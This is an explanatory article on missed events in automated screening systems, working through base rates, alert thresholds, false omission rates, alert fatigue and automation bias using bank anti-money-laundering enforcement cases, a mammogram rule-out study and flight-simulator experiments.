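# Over-reliance on automated alerts and missed events in data-screening systems

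## How automated screening works and where events are lost

Automated screening uses software to sort a large stream of items into a small group that people examine and a large group that they mostly leave alone. Banks screen payments for fraud and money laundering this way, insurers screen claims, hospitals screen patients' vital signs, and breast clinics screen X-rays. The items that matter are usually rare, and staff could not study every item with equal care.

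The *filter* is the software that scores and sorts the items. A *flag* is the filter's mark that an item needs attention, and a flag that interrupts someone is an *alert* (bankers use that word for any flag). The *reviewer* examines items after the filter and decides what to do. The reviewer used to be a person but can now be a language model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether models that audit software for security holes rely too heavily on the output of a conventional code scanner.

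Screening can miss a real event, meaning an item the system is meant to catch, when the filter does not flag it and nobody looks further. A reviewer can also dismiss a correctly flagged event along with many false alerts.

### One transfer, from collection to action

Suppose a transfer of $4,800 in stolen money arrives in a student's account and leaves for another bank within the hour. The student is a money mule, someone whose account criminals use to pass funds along. The transfer is a real event, though nobody at the bank knows it yet.

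The payment record first has to reach the filter, with a code for the type of transaction, before the filter can score it. Some filters apply a single rule, such as a dollar limit. Others apply many overlapping rules, or compare the transfer with the customer's history and with similar customers. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for US bank examiners, describes all of these methods. If the score is above the *threshold*, the filter flags the transfer. The bank chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more real events but also produces more flags to read.

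The flagged transfer joins a queue, and an analyst opens it alongside the customer's file. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes an anti-money laundering (AML) workflow in which the analyst can explain the transfer as harmless, keep watching the account, or escalate it to an investigation. If she escalates, an investigator or a committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report, the form US banks use to notify the government of possible crime. The bank normally has 30 days to file. Under the FFIEC manual, that period starts only when a reviewer has judged the activity suspicious, so time in the queue does not count, but the bank should still review the flag within a reasonable time. After filing, the bank still has to decide whether to restrict or close the student's account.

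A transfer that the filter does not flag can still be discovered if a teller refers the student's account or a police request draws attention to it.

### Four places to lose it

Suppose the bank handles 100,000 transfers in a month and 200 of them carry stolen money. The *base rate*, the share of all incoming items that contain a real event, is then 0.2%. The card transactions studied in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) had about the same share of fraud.

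Suppose that 10,000 of the transfers run through a payment app that nobody connected to the filter, and that 20 of the 200 stolen sums are among them. Those 20 are missed because they are never scored. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), issued by the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau against TD Bank, describes a real gap of this kind. The bank's monitoring system lacked the codes it needed to screen 98% of domestic transfers on the network that carries payrolls and bill payments. (TD Bank admitted the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of the order.) The IRS announcement *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that 92% of all transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. Most of that money was presumably legitimate, so the figure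 doesn't measure how much crime the bank missed. To prevent such gaps, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), in its guidance *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, asks staff to check that transaction codes feed into the monitoring system, and the Australian regulator AUSTRAC, in *Transaction monitoring*, asks that monitoring draw on all sources of customer and transaction data.

That leaves 180 stolen sums for the filter to score. It flags 135 and misses 45. Real events that the filter misses are called *false negatives*, and a badly placed threshold alone can produce them. The FFIEC manual gives the example of a filter that flags only daily cash above $10,000, even though people who want to avoid a report commonly deposit slightly less.

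A bank can also limit alerts to match its staffing. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) against U.S. Bank describes caps on alerts from the six busiest of the bank's 22 automated queries, and an employee's note that the number of alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". Another rule blocked new alerts on any account that had produced one in the previous 90 days, however suspicious the new activity looked. The bank reviewed three sample queries in 2013 and concluded that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

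The filter has flagged 1,000 transfers, of which 135 are real and 865 are *false alarms*. The analysts dismiss 25 of the real ones. The student may have offered a plausible story, or the analyst may have closed hundreds of similar flags that month and found nothing. *Alert fatigue* means that people respond less to alerts, including correct ones, after seeing many of them. An unopened flag has the same result as a dismissed one. In a 2013 review of wire transfers at U.S. Bank, more than 57,000 customers had set off alerts (some may be duplicates), and the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them. TD Bank had a backlog of over 70,000 alerts in 2018.

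Suppose that 10 of the 110 transfers the analysts accept as suspicious lead to nothing, because the request to close the account sits in someone's inbox and the money keeps moving. FinCEN found that TD Bank customers received more than $5 billion into accounts awaiting closure from 2018 to 2021. One customer was a brokerage firm based in Ecuador, with over $200 million in suspicious foreign activity. Investigators asked to close its account in October 2018, but it kept trading without restriction until July 2019. The bank did file reports on the firm during that time, so anyone measuring missed events has to decide beforehand which actions count as a response.

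### The filter's misses and the system's misses

A *missed event* is a real event on which the whole system, filter and reviewer together, fails to act. The invented bank has 100 missed events: 20 were never collected, 45 scored below the threshold (the filter's false negatives), 25 were dismissed and 10 were accepted without action. *Sensitivity* is the share of real events that are flagged or detected. The filter flagged 135 of the 180 real events among the transfers it scored, so a vendor could truthfully report a sensitivity of 75%. The sensitivity of the whole system is 50%.

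A reviewer with access to unflagged items may also catch what the filter missed. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, therefore keep separate error rates for the tool alone and for the tool and its user combined. By contrast, *AMLgentex* (2025), a work on simulated money-laundering data, uses "false negative" for both a transaction that the monitoring system misses and a case that an investigator wrongly closes.

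Two further measures describe the flagged and unflagged items separately. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flags that mark a real event, here 135 out of 1,000, or 13.5%. The *false omission rate* is the share of unflagged items that contain a real event, here 45 of the 89,000 transfers that were scored but not flagged, or about one in 2,000.

### Reliance, compliance and the errors they lead to

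*Compliance* means acting because the system raises a flag, and *reliance* means taking no action because it raises none. Both are usually sensible, but they lead to errors when the filter is wrong. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong flag or wrong advice despite contrary information. For example, an analyst freezes an honest customer's account after a false alarm, although the file in front of her explains the payment. An *omission error* is failing to act on an event because the automation did not flag it, as when she leaves the student's account alone despite other signs of trouble. Alberdi and colleagues say that undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance leads to omission errors.

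*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output over other available information. Psychologists coined the term while studying pilots in simulated flights. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of this tendency. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, according to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025).

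An analyst who dismisses a correct flag has complied too little with the software, which fits neither kind of error. Human-factors researchers call this disuse of the automation. Telling staff to trust the software less may therefore reduce omission errors but lead them to dismiss more correct flags.

Alberdi and colleagues also argue that "over-reliance" is often the wrong diagnosis for an omission error. If only one unflagged transfer in 2,000 is bad, an analyst with a full queue can reasonably spend her time on the flags, even though she will miss the student. Reviewers can also miss events for reasons that don't involve trust. Checking false alarms takes time, and a hurried reviewer searches less thoroughly. Reviewers know they cannot raise the alarm on everything, so one who acts on many flags may start to demand stronger evidence before acting on an unflagged item.

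The argument grew out of a case study of computer-aided detection in breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. The software reduced errors for some readers on some cases and increased them for others, and the harm could occur even among readers who said they mistrusted it. This is decent evidence that complacency is not the sole explanation. Alberdi and colleagues' full account of the causes is more tentative, since they present it as incomplete and don't estimate how much each cause contributes.

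### Where the reviewer stands

A reviewer can catch a false negative only if she can see it. If a bank's filter shows analysts only the flagged transfers, an analyst cannot catch a bad transfer that scores too low, however vigilant she is. Any over-reliance is in the design of the process. Evaluating such a system requires evidence about the filter's coverage and sensitivity. Experiments on analysts' attention would help explain why they dismiss flags, but could not show how many unflagged transfers were bad.

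Other filters order or mark items that people still read. A radar operator whose software highlights targets can see the rest of the screen, so an unhighlighted target becomes a missed event only if the operator overlooks it too. The relevant measure is whether the operator finds fewer unhighlighted targets than she would have found without the software. An ordered list can, in effect, remove items without anyone deciding that it should, if staff never get past the top of the queue.

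The filter's output can also serve as a second opinion, shown after the person has decided. In the breast-screening procedure that Alberdi and colleagues studied, a reader who had already decided to recall a woman for more tests was not supposed to reverse that decision after seeing the software's marks. If readers follow that rule, the software can add recalls but not remove any. However, they may break the rule or put off the real decision until the marks appear. Making people record a first decision also takes time, which can shorten the search. This arrangement is useful to researchers because each case yields a decision before the software's output and another after it. If the reader sees the output from the start, the same software counts as marking rather than a second opinion. A result from one of these arrangements does not necessarily apply to another.

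### Why false negatives are hard to see

The bank has a record of its false alarms because someone looked at the flags, but it has no record of the fraud it missed among the 89,000 transfers that nobody opened. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) describes the same gap in insurance, where a company observes fraud only in the claims it investigates and typically never picks those with the lowest scores. Retraining the model on these investigations can make the gap worse, because a new kind of fraud that scores low contributes nothing to the data. In the paper's simulations, always investigating the highest-scored claims could leave the model with wrong estimates even as cases accumulated. Drawing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud, appeared to correct this. These findings rest on simulations and conjectured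 conditions, so they show how the problem can arise but don't measure its size at any insurer.

A victim of card fraud may eventually complain, but *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that the complaint may come days later and that some customers rarely check their statements. A money mule has little reason to report himself. A conviction would confirm the laundering, but according to *AMLgentex*, banks rarely learn of court outcomes promptly, if at all.

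Performance measures tend to be based on the available records. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, lists alert volumes, alert productivity, the ratio of alerts to reports and coverage of known warning signs among the measures in current use. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports a month of live screening for money mules in which the yield of alerts rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%. That increase could save the three analysts a good deal of wasted work, but yield does not measure how many mules went unflagged, and a filter can often improve its yield by flagging fewer accounts.

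The records of flagged items are also incomplete. A bank that treats a payment as fraud may never learn whether it was right. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) models this problem. Dismissed alerts can leave little record, because a bank need not document a decision not to file a report under FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued with US bank regulators.

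The direct way to find false negatives is to examine some unflagged items. U.S. Bank did this from 2007 to April 2012, giving investigators samples of activity from just below its alert thresholds. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. That rate applies only to activity just below the thresholds, where misses should be most common, and a report records a suspicion, not a proven crime. The rate was still high enough that some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. The bank kept its caps on alerts and ended the testing. FinCEN concluded that it stopped the tests because they showed it was failing to address an ongoing problem. A later look-back, mostly covering six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led to 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that the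 bank had missed because it suppressed alerts.

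## How a threshold trades missed events against workload

In 2012 U.S. Bank had 30 money-laundering investigators and more than $340 billion in assets, according to FinCEN. Lower alert thresholds would have caught more of the suspicious activity the bank was missing, but they would also have given the investigators more harmless alerts to read. How much extra reading it takes to catch each additional event depends mainly on how rare the events are and how well the filter distinguishes them from everything else.

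### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

Write p for the base rate and s for the filter's sensitivity. The calculation also needs the *false alarm rate*, f, which is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. Among all items, a share p × s are real events with a flag, and a share (1 − p) × f are harmless items with a flag. The positive predictive value is the real part of that total:

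positive predictive value = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

This formula is Bayes' theorem applied to flags. For the 90,000 transfers that the invented bank scored, p is 0.2% and s is 75%. The filter flagged 865 of the 89,820 harmless transfers, so f is just under 1%. The formula gives 13.5% as the share of flags that were correct, which matches a direct count. Despite the low value of f, more than six flags in seven were false because harmless transfers outnumbered stolen ones by 499 to 1.

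Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a million people, the test would correctly pick out 99 of the 100 who are sick, along with 9,999 who are well. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. People tend to guess a much higher number. The *base-rate fallacy* is the habit of ignoring how rare the disease is.

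Axelsson studied software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. He imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. If the software catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, the office gets about three alarms a day, and two of them are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. But if the false alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real even when the software catches every intrusion. Improving the sensitivity can't do much about this, because there are so many harmless events that the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate.

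The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs were guesses, and they depend on what counts as one item. Software that scored whole user accounts would face a higher base rate than software that scored log records. Axelsson conceded that his scenario fits some detectors less well, namely those that look for unusual behaviour, since they may be trying to tell one user from another and an attack might then touch more than one event. He also believed that a security officer would stop taking alarms seriously if half of them were false. He had no experiments on computer security to support this, and relied on research about operators of power stations, mills and ships. (Later sections cover how reviewers' behaviour changes when people measure it.)

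He also worked out how far to trust the absence of an alarm, where the rarity of intrusions has the opposite effect. Even if the software caught neither of the day's two intrusions, an event without an alarm would still be harmless 99.998% of the time. When the events a filter looks for are rare, its false omission rate is therefore almost always tiny, even if it misses all of them. An analyst who sometimes looks through unflagged transfers and never finds anything wrong has learned very little about the filter's sensitivity.

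### Setting the threshold by cost

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive for a security team, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes "waiting-time" policies for responding to signals. The usual way to set a threshold between those extremes is to assign a cost to each kind of error.

Take a single transfer with a particular score. The *likelihood ratio* of that score is how many times more common it is among real events than among harmless items. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by p/(1 − p), the odds before anyone saw the score, gives the odds that this transfer is stolen. Leaving it alone has an expected cost equal to the chance that it is stolen times the cost of a miss. Flagging it has an expected cost equal to the chance that it is harmless times the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the cheaper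 choice under this condition:

likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Suppose a false alarm costs the bank $25 of an analyst's time and missing a stolen transfer costs $5,000. The right-hand side is then 499 × 25/5,000, or about 2.5, so the bank should flag any transfer whose score is at least 2.5 times as common among stolen transfers as among harmless ones. A transfer at that threshold has about a 0.5% chance of being stolen. For each stolen transfer with that score, analysts would review about 200 harmless ones, which would cost $5,000, the same as the miss they prevent. When misses are expensive enough, the cheapest threshold produces many false alarms, so a large share of false alarms doesn't show that a threshold is too low.

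The base rate matters as much as the costs. A bank with the same filter and costs but a tenth as much stolen money should require a likelihood ratio of about 25. A threshold that a vendor tuned on one bank's customers may be badly wrong for another's.

Each cost in the rule is the difference between the cost of a wrong decision and the cost of the right one for the same item. Optimal thresholds in medicine come from the same calculation, and *Finding the Optimal Threshold* gives it with four separate costs, for catching an event, missing one, raising a false alarm and correctly leaving an item alone. The "cost of a miss" is then the cost of missing an event minus the cost of catching it, since investigating a real mule takes time too. Many papers express the rule through the *ROC curve*, a plot of sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The slope of the curve at any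 point is the likelihood ratio at that threshold, so the best threshold is where the slope equals the right-hand side of the rule. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Assessment of the Scientific Information* (2005), on screening people exposed to radiation, derives the rule in this form.

A bank that sets its alert threshold by headcount is making an unstated judgment about how bad a missed event is compared with an unnecessary review. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, reports that U.S. Bank regularly tested activity just below its alert limits and found that more than 25%, and as much as 80%, of the tested transactions called for a suspicious activity report. At a rate of 50%, leaving the next alert unread is the better choice only if reading a harmless alert is at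 least as bad as missing a reportable one. At 80%, reading a harmless alert has to be at least four times as bad. It is hard to see how the bank could have defended either judgment, and nothing in the record suggests that it calculated the tradeoff.

The rule's weakness is that it assumes every false alarm does the same amount of harm and someone handles every flag properly. The fifth false alarm of the day may take ten minutes of an analyst's time, while the fiftieth may take just as long and also make her less careful with the next flag, which is real.

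### Adding the reviewer

To include the reviewer, write m_u for the share of unflagged real events that she misses and m_f for the share of flagged real events that she misses. A real event goes unflagged with probability 1 − s and gets a flag with probability s, so:

system miss rate = (1 − s) × m_u + s × m_f

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) derived this formula in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* for a radiologist reading breast X-rays with detection software. Alert fatigue raises m_f, and over-reliance raises m_u because the reviewer takes the lack of a flag to mean she needn't look.

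In an invented example, a reviewer working without software misses 30% of real events. She then gets a filter with 90% sensitivity.

| What happens to the reviewer | m_u | m_f | System miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags help her, and she searches unflagged items as before | 0.3 | 0.1 | 12% |
| Flags help her, and she ignores unflagged items | 1 | 0.1 | 19% |
| She dismisses many flags, and searches unflagged items as before | 0.3 | 0.4 | 39% |
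| She dismisses many flags and ignores unflagged items | 1 | 0.4 | 46% |

The second row shows over-reliance in its most extreme form, where she never catches anything the filter missed. She and the filter together miss 19% of events, which is more than the 12% they would have missed if she had kept searching, but less than the 30% she missed alone. Finding over-reliance in an experiment therefore isn't enough to show that the software does harm. Researchers also need to measure how people perform without it.

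Alert fatigue does much more damage in this example. At a sensitivity of 90%, the filter flags nine in ten real events, so a one-point rise in m_f adds nine times as many missed events as a one-point rise in m_u. If the reviewer ignores all unflagged items, the filter is worth having only if she misses fewer than about 22% of the flagged events. Misses among unflagged events matter more when the filter is less sensitive. At a sensitivity of 50%, the reviewer in the second row would miss 55% of events, far more than she missed alone.

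The same formula applies to the invented bank. Nobody there opens unflagged transfers, so m_u is 1. Analysts dismissed 25 of the 135 flagged stolen transfers and another 10 led to no action, so m_f is 26%. The system missed 80 of the 180 stolen transfers that the filter scored, or 44%. The formula excludes the 20 transfers that never reached the filter, so anyone using it has to add them back.

The right comparison for m_u, when checking for over-reliance, is the reviewer's unaided miss rate on the same unflagged events. Her overall miss rate is not a reliable substitute because, as Strigini and colleagues explain, some X-rays are hard for everyone, and the cancers that software misses may be ones that people would have missed too. Suppose the reviewer in the example, working alone, misses 60% of the events that the filter fails to flag and about 27% of those it flags, so her overall miss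 rate is still 30%. If someone later measures her m_u at 60%, the software hasn't changed her behaviour on the unflagged events.

The overlap also affects which filter to buy. Software with mediocre sensitivity could be very useful if it and the reader tend to miss different cancers, but even quite accurate software adds little if they miss the same ones. Strigini and colleagues warned that it isn't clear in advance how feasible it would be to estimate this overlap. They were also wary of applying miss rates from a trial to a clinic. Cancers typically make up a much larger share of cases in trials than in ordinary screening, where they are less than 1%, and this difference may itself change how readers behave.

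The formula also shows how lowering a threshold can increase missed events. In an invented example, a filter has a sensitivity of 80%, its reviewers miss 10% of flagged events, and nobody checks the unflagged records. The system misses 28% of events. Lowering the threshold raises the sensitivity to 95% but produces many more false alarms, and the reviewers begin to miss 30% of flagged events. The system now misses about 34%, even though the filter catches more. Raising a threshold could likewise reduce missed events if reviewers read more carefully when they have fewer flagged records and a larger share are real events.

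### Ruling out mammograms

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) examined what would happen if software cleared the lowest-risk mammograms (breast X-rays) without a radiologist reading them. They scored 114,229 screening mammograms recorded at one centre between 2006 and 2023 using Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer over the next year. In 864 cases (0.76%), the patient had a cancer diagnosis within 12 months.

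Radiologists had originally read all of these mammograms without Mirai sorting them first. They recalled the patient for more tests in 716 of the 864 cancer cases and missed the other 148, a miss rate of 17%. Because the radiologists' decisions were on record, Bernstein and colleagues could simulate a threshold and count the cancers below it that radiologists had caught.

| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
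|---|---|---|
| Mammograms ruled out | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of those, caught by radiologists | 30 | 141 |
| Of those, missed by radiologists too | 19 | 82 |
| Cancers left for radiologists to read | 815 | 641 |
| Of those, missed by radiologists | 129 | 66 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Net false omission rate | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Adjusted rate, assuming a 30% offset | −0.02% | 0.14% |

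The *gross false omission rate* is the ordinary false omission rate, the share of ruled-out mammograms that contain a cancer. At the higher threshold it is 223 out of 85,220, or about one in 380. Even at that rate, the ruled-out mammograms contain 26% of all the cancers.

The gross rate includes some cancers that radiologists had also missed. The *net false omission rate* counts only the cancers that radiologists had caught and the software would have cleared, which number 141 at the higher threshold and 30 at the lower one. It is the better measure of harm relative to current practice, provided that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms exactly as they did before.

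With fewer mammograms to read and a higher share of cancers among them, radiologists might catch some cancers that they used to miss. Knowing that software had selected those mammograms could also affect how they read them. The *adjusted net false omission rate* accounts for these extra catches. If radiologists caught 30% of the 66 cancers they had missed above the higher threshold, they would gain about 20, and the net loss would fall from 141 to 121. At the lower threshold, they would gain about 39 of the 129 they had missed, more than the 30 cancers lost. The adjusted rate is then slightly below zero, which Bernstein and colleagues round to zero and describe as no additional missed cancers.

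The 30% offset is hypothetical. The study has no data on how radiologists would read the smaller set of mammograms, and Bernstein and colleagues say "the true rate is unknown". They also tried 10%, 50% and 70%. Their counts imply that, at the lower threshold, radiologists would have to catch at least 23% of the cancers they used to miss to break even. With an offset of 10%, that threshold would lead to about 17 more missed cancers, and a clinic that wanted no net loss would have to lower the threshold to about 0.03, which rules out only 21% of mammograms. At the higher threshold, no offset is large enough, because even if radiologists caught all 66 cancers they had missed, the clinic would still miss 75 more cancers than before.

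Bernstein and colleagues call the higher threshold mathematically optimal, but it is optimal only under a particular assumption about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. They chose it by maximising *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus the share of harmless cases correctly cleared, minus one. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, pointed out that this assumption is built into the index and changes with how common the disease is. Youden's J sets the required likelihood ratio in the rule above at 1, which is right only if a miss is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. With 864 cancers among 114,229 mammograms, that comes to 131. The higher threshold is therefore right for a clinic that considers ruling out one cancer as bad as having a radiologist read 131 cancer-free mammograms. A clinic that considers a missed cancer worse than that should use a lower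 threshold. In a population with half as much cancer, the same index would raise the figure to about 263 readings, even though missing a cancer would be no worse than before.

As the threshold rises, the system saves fewer readings for each cancer it misses. Moving from no rule-out to the lower threshold saves about 1,370 readings for each missed cancer that radiologists would have caught. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one saves another 44,093 readings but misses another 111 such cancers, which is about 400 readings for each one. An average over the whole 75% does not show this drop.

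Ruling out mammograms also spares healthy patients unnecessary recalls. Radiologists had recalled 9,176 patients who turned out not to have cancer within the year. The higher threshold would have prevented 5,803 of those recalls and the lower one 2,444. The three false omission rates don't include this benefit, which could matter to a clinic with long waits for biopsies. The benefit might be smaller in practice, because radiologists who know that software selected the remaining cases might recall more people unnecessarily. Axelsson's argument applies here too, because 97.8% of the mammograms above the higher threshold belonged to patients without a diagnosis.

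The exact counts call for some caution because all the records come from a single centre, and the study included only patients with at least a year of follow-up there. If the software and the radiologist both missed a cancer that took longer than a year to surface, the study counted the patient as healthy. Mirai also used only two-dimensional images, while radiologists sometimes had three-dimensional ones. Bernstein and colleagues present the work as a method for clinics to use on their own data, and don't recommend either threshold. Experiments and the breast-screening trials covered later can test whether radiologists read a sorted pile differently.

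### Estimating what the filter missed

Radiologists had already read every mammogram in the study, so the filter's misses could be counted. Most organisations have no such complete review to compare against, so they have to estimate the misses by checking a sample of the unflagged items.

Suppose a reviewer opens n unflagged items chosen at random and finds no real events. If the false omission rate, the share of real events among all unflagged items, is q, the chance of finding none is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when q is about 3/n, so she can say with 95% confidence that the false omission rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

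The invented bank has 89,000 scored but unflagged transfers. If an analyst opens 300 of them and finds none stolen, the false omission rate is probably below 1%. But 1% of 89,000 is 890 missed stolen transfers, and the filter flagged only 135 stolen transfers, so its sensitivity could be as low as 13%. If the analyst opened 3,000 and found none stolen, the limit would fall to 89 missed transfers, and sensitivity would probably be at least 60%. Checking 3,000 transfers would mean opening three times as many as the bank flagged in the whole month.

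The filter missed 45 events. A sample of 300 would contain none of them about 86% of the time, and a manager could easily take that as proof that the filter works. When events are rare, anyone who reports a clean sample should also estimate how many misses are still possible and compare that number with the number of events caught.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst recognises a stolen transfer when she opens one. If she misses 30% of them, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.3/n. She may miss more than usual if she knows the filter has already cleared every item in the sample. Mixing the sampled items with ordinary flags, so that she can't tell which is which, would avoid that.

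Banks usually save effort by looking where misses are most likely. The HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, lists "above-the-line and below-the-line testing" among the methods banks commonly use to tune their thresholds. In these tests, the bank moves its current thresholds in both directions to find a better setting. If investigators find plenty of suspicious activity just below a threshold, it is too high. If the flags just above it are nearly all harmless, it may be too low, depending on how the bank weighs missed events against workload. U.S. Bank tested only below its thresholds.

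This is a good test of whether to move a threshold a little, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the filter misses overall. U.S. Bank's samples led to reports at rates between 25% and 80%. The bank's later review of the effect of its deficient monitoring over six months produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. That is about nine reports per hundred alerts. The rates aren't strictly comparable, since one report can cover several alerts and the later review may have covered more than the alert limits. Still, applying the near-threshold rate to all of the missing alerts would have predicted several times too many reports.

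Missed events can also score far below the threshold. A new laundering scheme that the filter's rules don't describe may score close to zero, and testing only near the threshold will miss it. Suppose the invented bank has 1,000 transfers just below its threshold and 88,000 far below it. Analysts open 200 of the transfers just below the threshold and find four stolen ones, which suggests about 20 in that group. They open 1,000 of the lower-scoring transfers and find none, but by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit for that group is still 264. Almost all of the uncertainty is in the lower-scoring group, so a bank that wants to know its sensitivity needs a random sample from there as well, even though most of those reviews will find nothing.

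Sampling takes far fewer checks when the bank is testing a second filter that screens the first filter's alerts, because real events are far more common among alerts than among all transfers. HKMA describes a bank that built a machine-learning model to score its alerts again. Staff review the high-risk alerts, while the system automatically closes the low-risk ones, subject to sample checks, and the bank tracks the percentage closed wrongly. If the invented bank closed 500 of its 1,000 flags this way and a random 300 of them proved harmless, at most about five of the 500 would be stolen transfers. The checks would not cover the 45 stolen transfers that were never flagged.

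US banks now have more discretion over how much of this testing they do. In April 2026 the OCC, which regulates national banks, issued the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) to announce new guidance written with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. This guidance replaced the agencies' 2011 guidance on testing models, and the bulletin also rescinded a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The new guidance still covers testing and comparing a model's output with actual outcomes, but the OCC says that banks won't face supervisory criticism for departing from it. It excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it, which seems to include a plain dollar limit on cash deposits. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank that uses a language model to close alerts can't use the guidance to decide how many closed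 alerts to check.

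## Laboratory experiments on people working with imperfect alarms

Bernstein and colleagues had to guess how radiologists would react once software had sorted their mammograms. Psychologists have measured such reactions since the early 1990s, mostly by testing students on simulated flight controls. In a simulation, the experimenter decides when the software will fail, and so has a complete record of its errors and each person's response to them.

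### Silent and mistaken prompts in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some students a computerised monitor to help with a simulated flight and had others watch the instruments unaided. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, seems to describe the same experiment in more detail, since the sample and error rates match. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes. Their most demanding task was keeping a moving target centred with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded.

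For half the students, the monitor announced events and recommended a response. It gave no alert for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew it could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

On average, students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and only one followed none. They underestimated the monitor's reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

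The students with the monitor did better overall, even though people usually quote these numbers as proof of automation bias. The monitor group responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the unaided group. They got about 11 more events right where the monitor worked and about six fewer where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that unaided participants outperformed the others, but that is true only of the events on which the monitor failed. Whether the monitor was worth using depends on how much harm the missed events would have done, and in this simulation every event counted the same.

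The 3% is too low as an estimate of how often unaided people fail. The unaided students handled only about 82% of the other 88 events correctly, although they had no more help with the six critical events than with the rest. One likely reason for the difference is the scoring. Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing a critical event, but counted only correct responses on the others. The comparison between the two groups is still fair because both were scored the same way.

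In a follow-up with 144 students, everyone had a monitor and some worked in pairs. They missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events, and having a partner made no detectable difference.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but nearly all of them shut the engine down anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running, so ignorance of the procedure can't explain the error.

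### Steady and changing reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an experiment in which 40 people steered by hand and managed fuel in a flight simulation while software monitored for system malfunctions. Participants had to catch the malfunctions that the software missed. Each person did four 30-minute sessions. For some, the share of malfunctions that the software detected stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

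After about 20 minutes, people using an aid with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the events it missed than people using an aid whose reliability changed. The researchers concluded that constant reliability had made them complacent. But when monitoring was the only task, people caught the missed events very efficiently, regardless of the aid's reliability. Trust in the aid therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since people with the same aid did well when they had nothing else to attend to.

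The experiment compared aids whose reliability stayed constant with aids whose reliability changed, and some of the constant aids were consistently poor. The result alone therefore does not show that people monitor less well as software improves. People may monitor a changing aid more closely because they keep noticing that it fails.

### Do false alarms also damage reliance?

Meyer (2001) defined compliance and reliance as separate responses, which let researchers ask which errors affect which response. Someone deciding whether to act on a flag needs the positive predictive value, and someone deciding whether to relax when there is no flag needs the false omission rate. If people responded ideally, a drop in the positive predictive value would reduce only compliance, and a rise in the false omission rate would reduce only reliance.

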